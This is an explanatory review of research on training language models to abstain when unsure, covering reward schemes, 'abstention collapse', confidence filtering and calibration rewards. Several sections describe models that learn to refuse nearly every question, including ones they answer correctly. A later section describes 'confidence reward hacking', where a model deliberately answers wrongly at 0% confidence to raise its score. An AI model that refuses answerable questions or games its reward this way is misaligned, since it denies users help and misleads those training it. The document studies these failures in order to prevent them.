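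The best reward depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they rank the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which assumes an error penalty of 1. At a penalty of 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 3.1 and the one trained with a reward of 0 scores −1.6.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with two smaller models. The experiment used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option.

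| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B: correct | Granite 2B: wrong | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct | Qwen3 4B: wrong | Qwen3 4B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Neither model abstained at a reward of −0.5, which makes sense because the implied threshold is 25% and a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. At rewards above −0.5, the same reward affected the two models very differently. At a reward of 0, Granite declined 78% of the questions and Qwen declined 16%.

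The test set had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by around ten percentage points, and the smaller differences may be chance. Training also didn't clearly help in every case. Before training, Qwen with the "I don't know" option got 65.4% of questions right and 27.3% wrong. Training with a reward of 0 reduced the share of correct answers by almost ten points and left the share of wrong answers about the same.

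Granite almost never abstained on a set of difficult math problems, which left the reward almost no abstentions to reinforce, so Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong. They describe this as a loss of only 10% in accuracy, which is roughly true relative to the untrained model. But reinforcement learning without the extra fine-tuning produced a model that never abstained and got 66% right and 34% wrong. The model that learned to abstain therefore gave 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per hundred problems, though the two runs used slightly different rewards for abstaining.

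Labelling the problems that Granite had missed "I don't know", instead of random ones, gave even worse results on the math problems, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to about 60% of the examples now having that label, which was too many for the model to recover from during reinforcement learning.

### A dose-response test with search agents

A developer can also leave the reward alone and add unanswerable questions to the training data, as Song, Shi and Zhao did with math problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They measured abstention on unanswerable questions. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, a study from July 2026, measured what this does to answerable ones. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several facts, with different shares of unanswerable questions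 in training. The response "not enough information" counted as an abstention. These are the averages over three tests, where precision is the share of the model's answers that were right:

| Unanswerable share of training questions | Accuracy | Refused | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 52.3% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 57.8% |
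| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 17.3% | 58.8% |

The first 10% appears to have caused no loss of correct answers. Going from 10% to 20% lost 5.8 points of correct answers and avoided 17.5 points of wrong ones. Going from 20% to 30% lost 12.0 points of correct answers and avoided only 10.9 points of wrong ones. In that last step, the model was barely better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold, since removing the same number at random would have lost 13.2 points of correct answers.

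The relationship appeared only when reinforcement learning started from the original model. When the researchers first taught the model to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, the unanswerable questions had almost no effect. Even when they made up 30% of the training questions, the model refused only 1.8% of the test questions. A likely reason is that GRPO can reinforce abstentions only if the model produces some, and a model that has just learned from successful searches seldom does. Developers therefore can't rely on a given share of unanswerable questions to produce a given rate of abstention.

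### Rewards that depend on the question

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward for abstaining that is higher on questions the model is likely to get wrong. Before training, they estimate the model's chance p of answering each training question correctly. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention starts at

1 − p^γ

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. They treat any p below 5% as 5%, so that the model keeps trying hard questions. If the estimate is accurate, answering earns p on average, so it pays whenever p is greater than 1 − p^γ. The threshold is 50% when γ is 1 and about 25% when γ is 0.2.

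A fixed reward of 0.25 would have the same threshold as a γ of 0.2, but the adaptive reward separates good and bad decisions more clearly. Abstaining earns 0.04 on a question with an 80% chance of success and 0.45 on one with a 5% chance. During training, the method also lowers the reward for abstaining if the model refuses more often than the estimates predict, and raises it if the model refuses less often.

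In the model first trained to imitate successful searches, the adaptive reward with a γ of 0.2 reduced accuracy from 55.2% to 52.9% and wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 reduced wrong answers to a similar level, 27.3%, but lost about four more correct answers per hundred questions, leaving accuracy at 48.8%. The adaptive reward's advantage may be slightly overstated, because the researchers identified 0.2 as the best γ from these same test results.

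The estimates come from an earlier checkpoint, so they can become outdated, just as labels can, and the adjustment during training corrects only the overall refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues also warn that people asking about minority cultures or topics covered mainly in less common languages could get more refusals, because models tend to know less about these subjects.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids old estimates by using the responses GRPO already collects. The model answers each question eight times. If at least one response is right, correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use an ordinary binary reward so that the model learns to answer what it can before it learns to be cautious.

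Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of what a model knows. If it gets a question right 10% of the time, eight attempts will include a right answer 57% of the time, and four attempts only 34%. With four attempts per question, more questions look impossible, and Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, fell from 42.7% to 32.2%.

Gao and colleagues also trained models with the three-way reward, and found a much higher cost than Wei and colleagues had. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions without documents:

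| Correct / wrong | Binary reward | Three-way reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wei and colleagues | 47.4% / 52.6% | 43.8% / 30.9% | not tested |
| Llama, Gao and colleagues | 56.3% / 43.7% | 34.9% / 11.5% | 42.7% / 16.7% |
| Qwen, Wei and colleagues | 31.9% / 67.8% | 23.5% / 25.0% | not tested |
| Qwen, Gao and colleagues | 37.0% / 63.0% | 11.9% / 5.1% | 26.3% / 24.2% |

The three-way reward lowered Llama's share of correct answers by 3.6 points in one study and 21.4 in the other. Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions itself, while Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, and their training settings also differed. Training on the same kind of question as the test probably helped the binary model more, which raises the baseline for comparison. The models that Gao and colleagues trained with the three-way reward were also far more cautious. The drop of 6 to 10 points in the *TruthRL*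 averages therefore does not apply to every model trained with this reward.

KARL reduced Llama's loss of correct answers to 13.6 points. Gao and colleagues write that their method reduces hallucinations "without sacrificing accuracy", but this is true only compared with the prompted model, which got 38.7% right.

Whether KARL improves on the three-way reward depends on the penalty for wrong answers. For Llama, KARL gave 7.8 more correct answers per hundred and 5.2 more wrong ones, so it scores higher unless the penalty exceeds 1.5 points. For Qwen, it gave 14.4 more correct answers and 19.1 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty is below about 0.75 points. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models because they use a different score, which is low for models that abstain very often.

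### Effects outside short factual questions

The evidence on general helpfulness is thin. Yang and colleagues tested it directly by giving their models requests such as summarization and creative writing. After the most cautious training, the average score on a 1 to 10 scale fell only from 8.62 to 8.56 when GPT-4 rated the responses, and from 5.56 to 5.52 with a second automated judge. But such requests seldom call for facts that the model lacks. Both judges were also language models, and the model they rated was a 2023 model with 13 billion parameters.

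Results vary more on math problems and reasoning puzzles. Wei and colleagues trained Llama models on CRAG and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The R-Tuning version abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right for the prompted model and 84.6% for TruthRL. Ordinary fine-tuning also reduced accuracy, to 16.3%, so most of R-Tuning's loss may have come from fine-tuning on short answers rather than from learning to abstain.

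Gao and colleagues likewise found little change on GSM8K after training with the three-way reward. Accuracy fell more on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. Llama got 53.4% right, compared with 63.2% when trained with the binary reward, and Qwen got 61.5%, compared with 71.5%. Llama had learned to abstain on factual questions, but it also abstained on 28.1% of these reasoning tasks. With KARL, accuracy was within a point of the binary reward's for Llama but 3.7 points below it for Qwen.

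Long answers are harder to assess, because a model can leave out correct details it is unsure of without saying "I don't know". Tests that classify each response as correct, wrong or abstained can't measure that loss. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has the same limitation, because long or open-ended responses need a finer score than these three categories allow.

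## Why do some models trained to abstain end up refusing almost everything?

A high enough reward for abstaining can stop a model from answering at all. When Jha and colleagues gave 0.3 points for "I don't know", Granite 2B declined every medical exam question. With that reward, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 65% likely to be right. Granite could get only about half of the questions right, so it had reason to decline many of them. It is harder to explain why a model would also refuse questions it would almost certainly get right.

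*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can end up refusing almost everything even when the penalty for errors is sensible. Under that penalty, a rational test-taker would answer the questions they know and decline the rest. But a language model learns through many small adjustments, which can lead it to decline everything and then keep it stuck there.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

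Suppose a model trains on 20 easy questions, each with a 95% chance of a right answer, and 80 hard ones, each with a 25% chance. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and an abstention scores 0, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above about 82%. On average, answering everything scores −235.5 points, answering only the easy questions scores 14.5, and answering nothing scores 0. A model that starts out answering everything can therefore get 235.5 of the 250 points it could gain by refusing every question.

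The model starts out answering nearly every question. Training rewards answering the easy questions, which earns 0.725 points on average, and penalizes answering the hard ones, which loses 3.125 on average. But the same parameters affect its decisions on all 100 questions. Each hard question has a larger effect on those parameters than each easy one, and there are four times as many hard questions, so the model becomes less likely to answer even the easy ones.

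Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's response probabilities move away from those of the original model. One might expect this to pull the model back before it stops answering. It doesn't, because the pull fades together with the reward signal. For a single question, the push on the model's tendency to answer is

g(1 − g) × [p − (1 − p)L − β(z − z₀)]

Here g is the probability that the model answers, and p is the probability that its answer is right. The current log-odds of answering, ln(g/(1 − g)), is z, the original model's log-odds is z₀, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Inside the brackets, p − (1 − p)L is the average score for answering, and the last term pulls the model back towards the original. Both are multiplied by g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.00001 when it answers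 once in 100,000 attempts.

The reward signal fades because a model that almost never answers is almost never rewarded for a correct answer. The KL penalty's pull toward the original model also fades because, when the answer rate is close to zero, even a large change in the log-odds of answering barely changes the response probabilities that the penalty compares. The penalty for refusing everything is also small. If the original model answered 88% of the time and β is 0.001, the penalty is about 0.002 points per question, while refusing everything in the example improves the reward by 2.4 points. The penalty for total refusal would be infinite if it were calculated in the opposite direction, averaging over the original model's responses, but developers normally average over the new model's responses.

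The average reward rises throughout the collapse, from −2.4 points per question towards 0 in the example. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. The reward curve climbs quickly and then levels off, much as it does when training succeeds. A developer therefore has to track the answer rate as well to notice the problem, preferably on questions the model is known to get right.

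### Three conditions for collapse

In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyze, a collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it.

A model trained to abstain can end up refusing almost everything if answering every question would lose points on average. Otherwise, training creates no overall pressure to answer less. In one simulation, the average chance of being right was 55%. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, the model learned the best policy. With a penalty of 4.5, it learned to answer nothing, although the best policy would have answered as many as 47% of the questions.

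**Questions share a decision mechanism with a limited range.** In the simulation, each question produces a confidence signal between 0 and 1, and a shared scale and offset turn that signal into a tendency to answer. Lowering the offset makes the model less willing to answer every question. If each question had its own setting, the model would become more willing to answer easy questions and less willing to answer hard ones, which is close to what the threshold rule requires. The limited range keeps easy questions from standing out enough to avoid the general fall. When the researchers removed the limit, the simulated model recovered.

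The model chooses whether to abstain during training. If it instead always answers and reports a confidence, and the developer compares that confidence with the threshold only after training, every question still provides an answer to learn from and the factor g(1 − g) disappears.

Difficult question sets can easily meet the first condition. On *AA-Omniscience*, which uses a penalty of 1, all but three of the more than 36 models in the launch results scored below zero. Che and colleagues infer that training these models with the same scoring would at first push them towards refusal. This inference assumes that each model already declines questions when its confidence is below a sharp cut-off, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether that is true.

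### When a penalty of 4.5 acts like a penalty of 1

The training algorithm can also change the penalty the developer chose. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When answers are rare, this division removes the effect of the penalty's size.

Suppose seven responses in a group of eight abstain and one answers. If the answer is right, it earns 1, the group's average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The answer's normalized score is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.65. If the answer is wrong, it earns −4.5, the average is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49. Its normalized score is (−4.5 + 0.56)/1.49, or about −2.65. A wrong answer therefore counts exactly as much as a right one, whether the penalty is 1, 4.5, 9 or 100.

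Only when the model answers less than about once per group does the chance of success above which training encourages an answer fall from 82% to 50%. Training then encourages the model to answer a question with a 60% chance of success, even though an answer loses 1.2 points on average under the developer's scoring. When answers are more common, the division changes the speed of learning but leaves the threshold at 82%, so training discourages the model from answering the same question. For questions with a chance of success between 50% and 82%, the two effects balance at an answer rate on the order of one response per group, so the group size, a technical setting, determines how often the model answers them.

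Some versions of the algorithm discard groups in which every response earns the same reward, and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the reward's average effect per generated response unchanged. When the model has a 0.1% chance of answering, all eight responses abstain in 99.2% of groups, so the developer must generate far more responses to find a usable group.

An exact calculation confirmed the effective penalty, as did training a four-parameter decision layer on top of a frozen language model. With penalties of 1, 4 and 9, the push was the same once answers became rare enough. The training runs on a full language model didn't test this result because they used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

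### Collapse in real language models

The full-model tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and trivia questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Che and colleagues chose a training mix on which the model would lose points if it answered everything. In this mix, 80% of the questions were ones the model got right 15–35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer instead of estimating it from samples.

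The researchers tracked how likely the model was to answer 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. The median probability started at 1.000 and fell to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs, which used different random seeds. By step 8,000 it was 0.00002 or less. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't lost its knowledge.

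In a control run for each seed, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random numbers. The median stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs, which is good evidence that the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient, which measures how strongly the reward pushes the model to change, was 0 in the collapsed models and 108 in the control. The KL penalty's pull towards the original model had also fallen to less than a billionth.

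The average reward rose early in training in two of the three runs, as the theory predicts. The third run collapsed before the first measurement period ended.

A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed but later recovered. This model was less likely to answer from the start. When it had the option to refuse, it attempted only 51% of the questions it could answer. During training, its median probability of answering easy questions collapsed by step 10, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, and returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The average probability ended at only 0.65, so the model was still declining a substantial share of the easy questions. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

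The theory allows for such a recovery. The weak remaining signal gradually favors the questions on which the model is most confident, until answering becomes worthwhile again. But the time this takes grows exponentially with how far the model must separate these questions from the rest. Stopping the 7B run at step 5,000 would have produced a model that refused almost everything, and the 1.5B runs showed no recovery in 8,000 steps.

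The experiments support the mechanism, but they don't show how often it occurs in practice. Both models belong to the same family, and the researchers built the training mix to meet the conditions for collapse. The models also had to choose between two symbols, whereas in an ordinary conversation a model can refuse in many words and at any point in its response. The proof doesn't fully cover an ordinary language model, where the same parameters control both whether the model answers and what it says.

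Gao and colleagues found a similar collapse without a forced first token. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with the three-way reward and 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on every question. Batches of 128 or 256 questions reduced the problem. They call this collapse the "abstention trap" and trace it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are especially common early in training. Training on these groups always pushes the model toward abstaining, and learning stops once every response is an abstention.

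A model can also get stuck answering almost every question, since g(1 − g) is just as small at that extreme. When Gao and colleagues used a binary reward for every question in the first stage of training, the model stopped abstaining and didn't start again in the second stage.

### Why other models keep answering

The three-way reward doesn't always make a model refuse almost everything. Wei and colleagues used it to train a Llama model that still answered 76% of CRAG questions when it had retrieved documents. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, mainly because the penalty in Wei's study was already 1, so normalization couldn't change it, and because answering every training question may not have lost points, especially with documents to consult.

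The starting scores fit the second reason. Before training, Llama with documents got 48.8% of CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong, a small net gain at a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. The Llama model that collapsed into refusal on Natural Questions had started with a clear net loss, at 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong. But Qwen2.5 7B without documents also started with a net loss on CRAG, at 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, and it still answered about a third of the questions after training. So a model that starts out losing points on average doesn't always end up refusing everything, at least over a training run of that length.

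Che and colleagues add that a rising reward doesn't rule out a collapse into refusing almost everything. This caveat doesn't cast doubt on the CRAG results, because that study measured the answer rate directly.

### Rewards that respond to the answer rate

A fixed reward for abstaining can make a model abstain too often or too rarely. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for expressing uncertainty. When that amount was 0.5 or more, Llama 3.1 8B came to express uncertainty on every training problem, while Qwen3-8B almost never did. Before training, Llama got 19% of the test problems right and Qwen got 75%.

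On this scale, a reward of 0.5 is equivalent to the three-way reward. It favors abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, however many responses already abstain, so nothing pushes back as abstention spreads. UCPO, the training method that Zeng and colleagues propose, adds such a push. It compares right and wrong answers only with each other, and gives abstentions a separate push proportional to

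W/(U + W) × (1 − U) − R/(R + W) × U

where R, W and U are the shares of the group's responses that are right, wrong and abstaining. Suppose a group has one right answer, two wrong ones and five abstentions. With a fixed reward of 0.5, the group's average is 0.44, so training encourages even more abstention. The UCPO formula gives about −0.10, which discourages it.

This prevents both extremes, but it also departs from the threshold rule. If nine in ten of the model's attempts at a question are right, the formula encourages abstaining until 22% of the responses are abstentions. If one in ten is right, it starts to discourage abstaining at 72%. With a penalty of 1, a model following the threshold rule would always answer the first question and never answer the second.

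After UCPO training, Llama abstained on 39% of the math problems and 47% of the multiple-choice questions on general subjects. Without the part of the method that adjusts the reward, both figures rose to about 80%. Under the full method, the models abstained mostly on harder questions, but many abstentions replaced correct answers. On the multiple-choice tests, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with a binary reward correctly answered 46% of the questions that the UCPO version had declined, compared with 73% of all the questions.

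*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. It starts from the three-way reward and normalizes the scores as usual, then adds 1 − 2p to the score of each abstention, where p is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right. The adjustment is +1 when every attempt was wrong, 0 when half were right and −1 when all were right. In a group with two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, p is 0.4 and each abstention gains 0.2. Adding the adjustment to the reward before normalization would raise the group's average on hard questions and weaken the signal from the few right answers. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

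The evidence that TIAR improves on the plain three-way reward is weak. In Llama 3.1 8B, it had a better abstention F1, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary abstentions, on 17 of 31 sets of questions from AbstentionBench. Average accuracy was almost unchanged, at 72.6% compared with 72.7%. The results come from one run of 20 training steps on 656 questions, which is too short to show whether the method prevents a slow collapse. TIAR also couldn't revive a model that had already collapsed, because when all eight responses abstain, there are no attempts from which to calculate p and the method makes no adjustment.

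## Should abstention be trained into the model or decided afterwards?

A developer can avoid the collapse into refusal by keeping abstention out of training. The model answers every question, a confidence estimator scores each answer, and the system replaces low-scoring answers with "I don't know". Moving the cut-off changes the answer rate immediately, so a medical service and a quiz app could run the same model with different cut-offs. Changing the answer rate of a model that has learned to decline usually means training it again.

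*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang et al., October 2026) compared the two designs on short factual questions. Filtering the answers of a model trained only for accuracy worked about as well as the best abstention training tested, and clearly better than two other abstention methods. A third design trains the model to report its confidence and lets the user set the cut-off.

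### Four ways to score an answer

The estimator that takes the least compute uses the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens it writes. Zhang and colleagues average the log probabilities of the tokens in the final answer, leaving out the reasoning before it.

Self-evaluation needs one more prompt, containing the question, the model's own answer and a request to judge whether the answer is true. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

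Other estimators measure agreement between samples, since a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it makes up. For semantic entropy, Zhang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then calculated

entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the samples in each group. If all ten samples name the same year, the entropy is 0. If eight say 1972 and two say 1974, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Lower entropy means higher confidence.

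A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on the activations at the last token of each response, using questions where they already knew whether the model was right.

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because every question needs ten extra answers and a comparison of their meanings. A probe adds almost no computation once fitted, but it needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet usually lacks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a compromise in which a probe predicts semantic entropy from a single pass through the model.

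Agreement also fails to reveal repeated mistakes, because the entropy is zero when a model makes the same mistake ten times out of ten. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore combines semantic entropy with a correctness probe that uses the activations from just before the model starts to answer.

### Setting the cut-off with a guarantee

An estimator ranks answers, but the developer still has to choose a cut-off. Conformal abstention chooses one from a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers, and limits how often the system will be wrong on new questions. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use the lowest cut-off at which

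(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration questions, k is the number of wrong answers that get past the cut-off, and α is the highest acceptable wrong-answer rate. With 499 questions and an α of 5%, the cut-off may let through at most 24 wrong answers. The added 1 treats the next question as one the model will get wrong, which allows for luck in a small sample.

The guarantee holds for any model and any confidence score. A poor score makes the model abstain more often but doesn't push errors above the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues computed their score by sampling several responses from Gemini Pro and having the model judge how many of them matched. On a dataset with long responses, this score led to much less abstention than scores based on token probabilities. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, the two kinds of score did about equally well.

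The guarantee only limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system abstains on. A system that abstains on 90% of questions and gets half of the rest wrong therefore meets a 5% limit. The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too low.

A developer might prefer to limit risk, the share of the given answers that are wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the least abstention that this requires. A perfect estimator would withhold only wrong answers, so if a share μ of all answers is wrong and the target risk is α, the system must abstain on at least

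(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the questions. The 100-question model from the start gets 39.5% wrong when it answers everything, so reaching a risk of 5% takes at least 36% abstention. It actually had to abstain on 60%, because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. On Natural Questions, the five open models that Kotte averaged were wrong 80% of the time, so a 10% target would require them to abstain on at least 78% of the questions.

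Conformal methods also assume that new questions resemble the calibration set. Kotte set the cut-off on one dataset and applied it to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. The system exceeded the target error rate in 14 of 16 such cases. A developer who calibrates on trivia therefore can't rely on the guarantee for questions about tax law.

### Comparing methods at the same answer rate

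Accuracy and the wrong-answer rate both depend on how many questions a model answers, so neither can show which of two models is better at choosing which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also get 99% right if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

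To make the comparison fair, they counted how many questions an abstention-trained model answered and kept the same number of the other system's most confident answers. They first compared TruthRL, the method that uses the three-way reward, with its starting model plus a filter. The tests covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, which the models answered without consulting documents.

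The table gives the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| What decides whether to abstain | Withheld answers that would have been wrong |
|---|---|
| Filter using token probability | 59.47% |
| Filter using self-evaluation | 74.84% |
| Filter using semantic entropy | 84.64% |
| The model itself, after TruthRL training | 84.29% |

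TruthRL seems to have taught the model a good deal about when to abstain if the comparison is with token probability, but it shows no such advantage over semantic entropy. Its risk was still lower than with semantic entropy, at 26.9% compared with 31.3%. Zhang and colleagues' risk equation separates this 4.4-point gap into two effects. Better answers lowered TruthRL's risk by about 5.1 points, and slightly worse choices about what to withhold raised it by about 0.7.

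"Would have been wrong" refers to the starting model's answers, so an abstention counts as good even if TruthRL had since taught the model the correct answer. The 84.29% figure may therefore slightly overstate how well TruthRL abstains, which strengthens the conclusion that its advantage came from answering better.

### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If better answers explain the advantage, a developer could train for those alone. Zhang and colleagues trained each model with an ordinary binary reward and filtered its answers afterwards. They compared the result with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, using the same starting models and training questions. These are the average risks at each method's own answer rate:

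| Compared with | Risk of that method | Starting model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% | 22.83% |
| TruthRL (mean of three abstention rewards) | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% | 27.27% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% | 25.53% |

With a probe, the accuracy-trained model's risk was 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's, 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. The untrained starting model also beat R-Tuning and UCPO once it had a filter.

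The result against TruthRL is much closer. Filtering won 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where it led by about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's average risk was 0.3 points lower. When filtering uses semantic entropy instead of a probe, the overall difference shrinks to 0.2 points. The two methods therefore seem roughly equal in quality, and the main reason to prefer filtering is that its answer rate can be adjusted.

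That reason is strong because the abstention reward turned out to control the answer rate poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. In eight of the nine combinations, the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points. With Qwen2.5-7B, raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 made the answer rate drop abruptly, and further increases changed it little. Wei and colleagues had found that the answer rate responded more smoothly to the same rewards when Llama had documents to consult, so the reward may control it better in some settings than in others.

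Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but in Llama 3.1 8B it often made three confidence estimators (token probability, self-evaluation and semantic entropy) less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to each trained model. The gain in accuracy usually outweighed the weaker confidence signals, and training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at equal answer rates.

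A developer can also filter the answers of a model that already abstains. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to the TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat their own method at low answer rates but did worse closer to TruthRL's usual rate. Filtering can only lower the answer rate, because the model has produced no answer to the questions it declined.

Some evidence comes from mathematics rather than factual recall. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a binary reward to solve competition problems under a strict token limit. Their confidence score averages the negative log-probabilities of the least likely 10% of tokens in the final explanation and answer, so it needs only one response per problem. A conformal cut-off then limits the wrong-answer rate to a target of 6.5%.

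On the DAPO problem set, the filtered model got 33.9% right and 7.1% wrong. A model trained with an error penalty of 1 got 29.4% right and 10.2% wrong, so filtering did better on both counts. The 7.1% is above the target, which can happen because the guarantee holds only on average. Chen and Li also filtered the penalty-trained models and the models trained to abstain explicitly. With the tighter of their two token limits, the model trained only for accuracy still had the best score, measured as right answers minus wrong ones, in all twelve comparisons.

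Filtering still involves a tradeoff, because it withholds right answers as well as wrong ones. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, it cut wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8% and right answers from about 29% to 17%, or roughly one right answer lost for every two wrong ones withheld.

Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their method on larger models, with retrieved documents or on agents that carry out long tasks. Their filter also accepts or rejects each answer as a whole, so removing one doubtful date from a biography would require a separate score for each claim.

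### Training a model to report its confidence

A developer can also train the model to give a confidence percentage with every answer. The user can then choose the cut-off for abstaining, so it doesn't have to be trained into the model.

If a model is rewarded with a calibration score such as the Brier score, it can improve its score on a hard question by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model with a probability p of being right minimizes its expected penalty by stating q = p, which makes that penalty p(1 − p). This is 0.21 for a question with a 30% chance of success, but zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

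Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − (q − (1 if right, otherwise 0))²

When the stated confidence is honest, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². It rises with p, so the model always does best with the answer most likely to be right. The fix doesn't work with every calibration score. The logarithmic score has no limit on its penalties, and a single point for correctness can't always make up for them, as this example shows for a question with a 30% chance of success:

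| Reward | Best answer, 30% confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | 0 |
| Brier score plus correctness | 0.09 | 0 |
| Logarithmic score plus correctness | −0.31 | 0 |

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this behavior "confidence reward hacking" and shows it can arise on practical datasets. If the reward treats abstentions as wrong, the model can exploit it in the same way by outputting "I don't know" with 0% confidence.

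Che and colleagues add that if a right answer earns w points on top of the Brier score, the expected reward changes with p, the model's chance of success, at a rate of w − 1 + 2p. At w = 0, that rate is negative for every question with less than a 50% chance of success. At w = 1, the weight that Damani and colleagues used, it falls to zero as p approaches zero, so the model has almost no incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Any weight above 1 keeps the rate positive for every question.

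Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. They compared it with a model trained on a binary reward, and measured that model's confidence in several ways. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

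| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | AUROC, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
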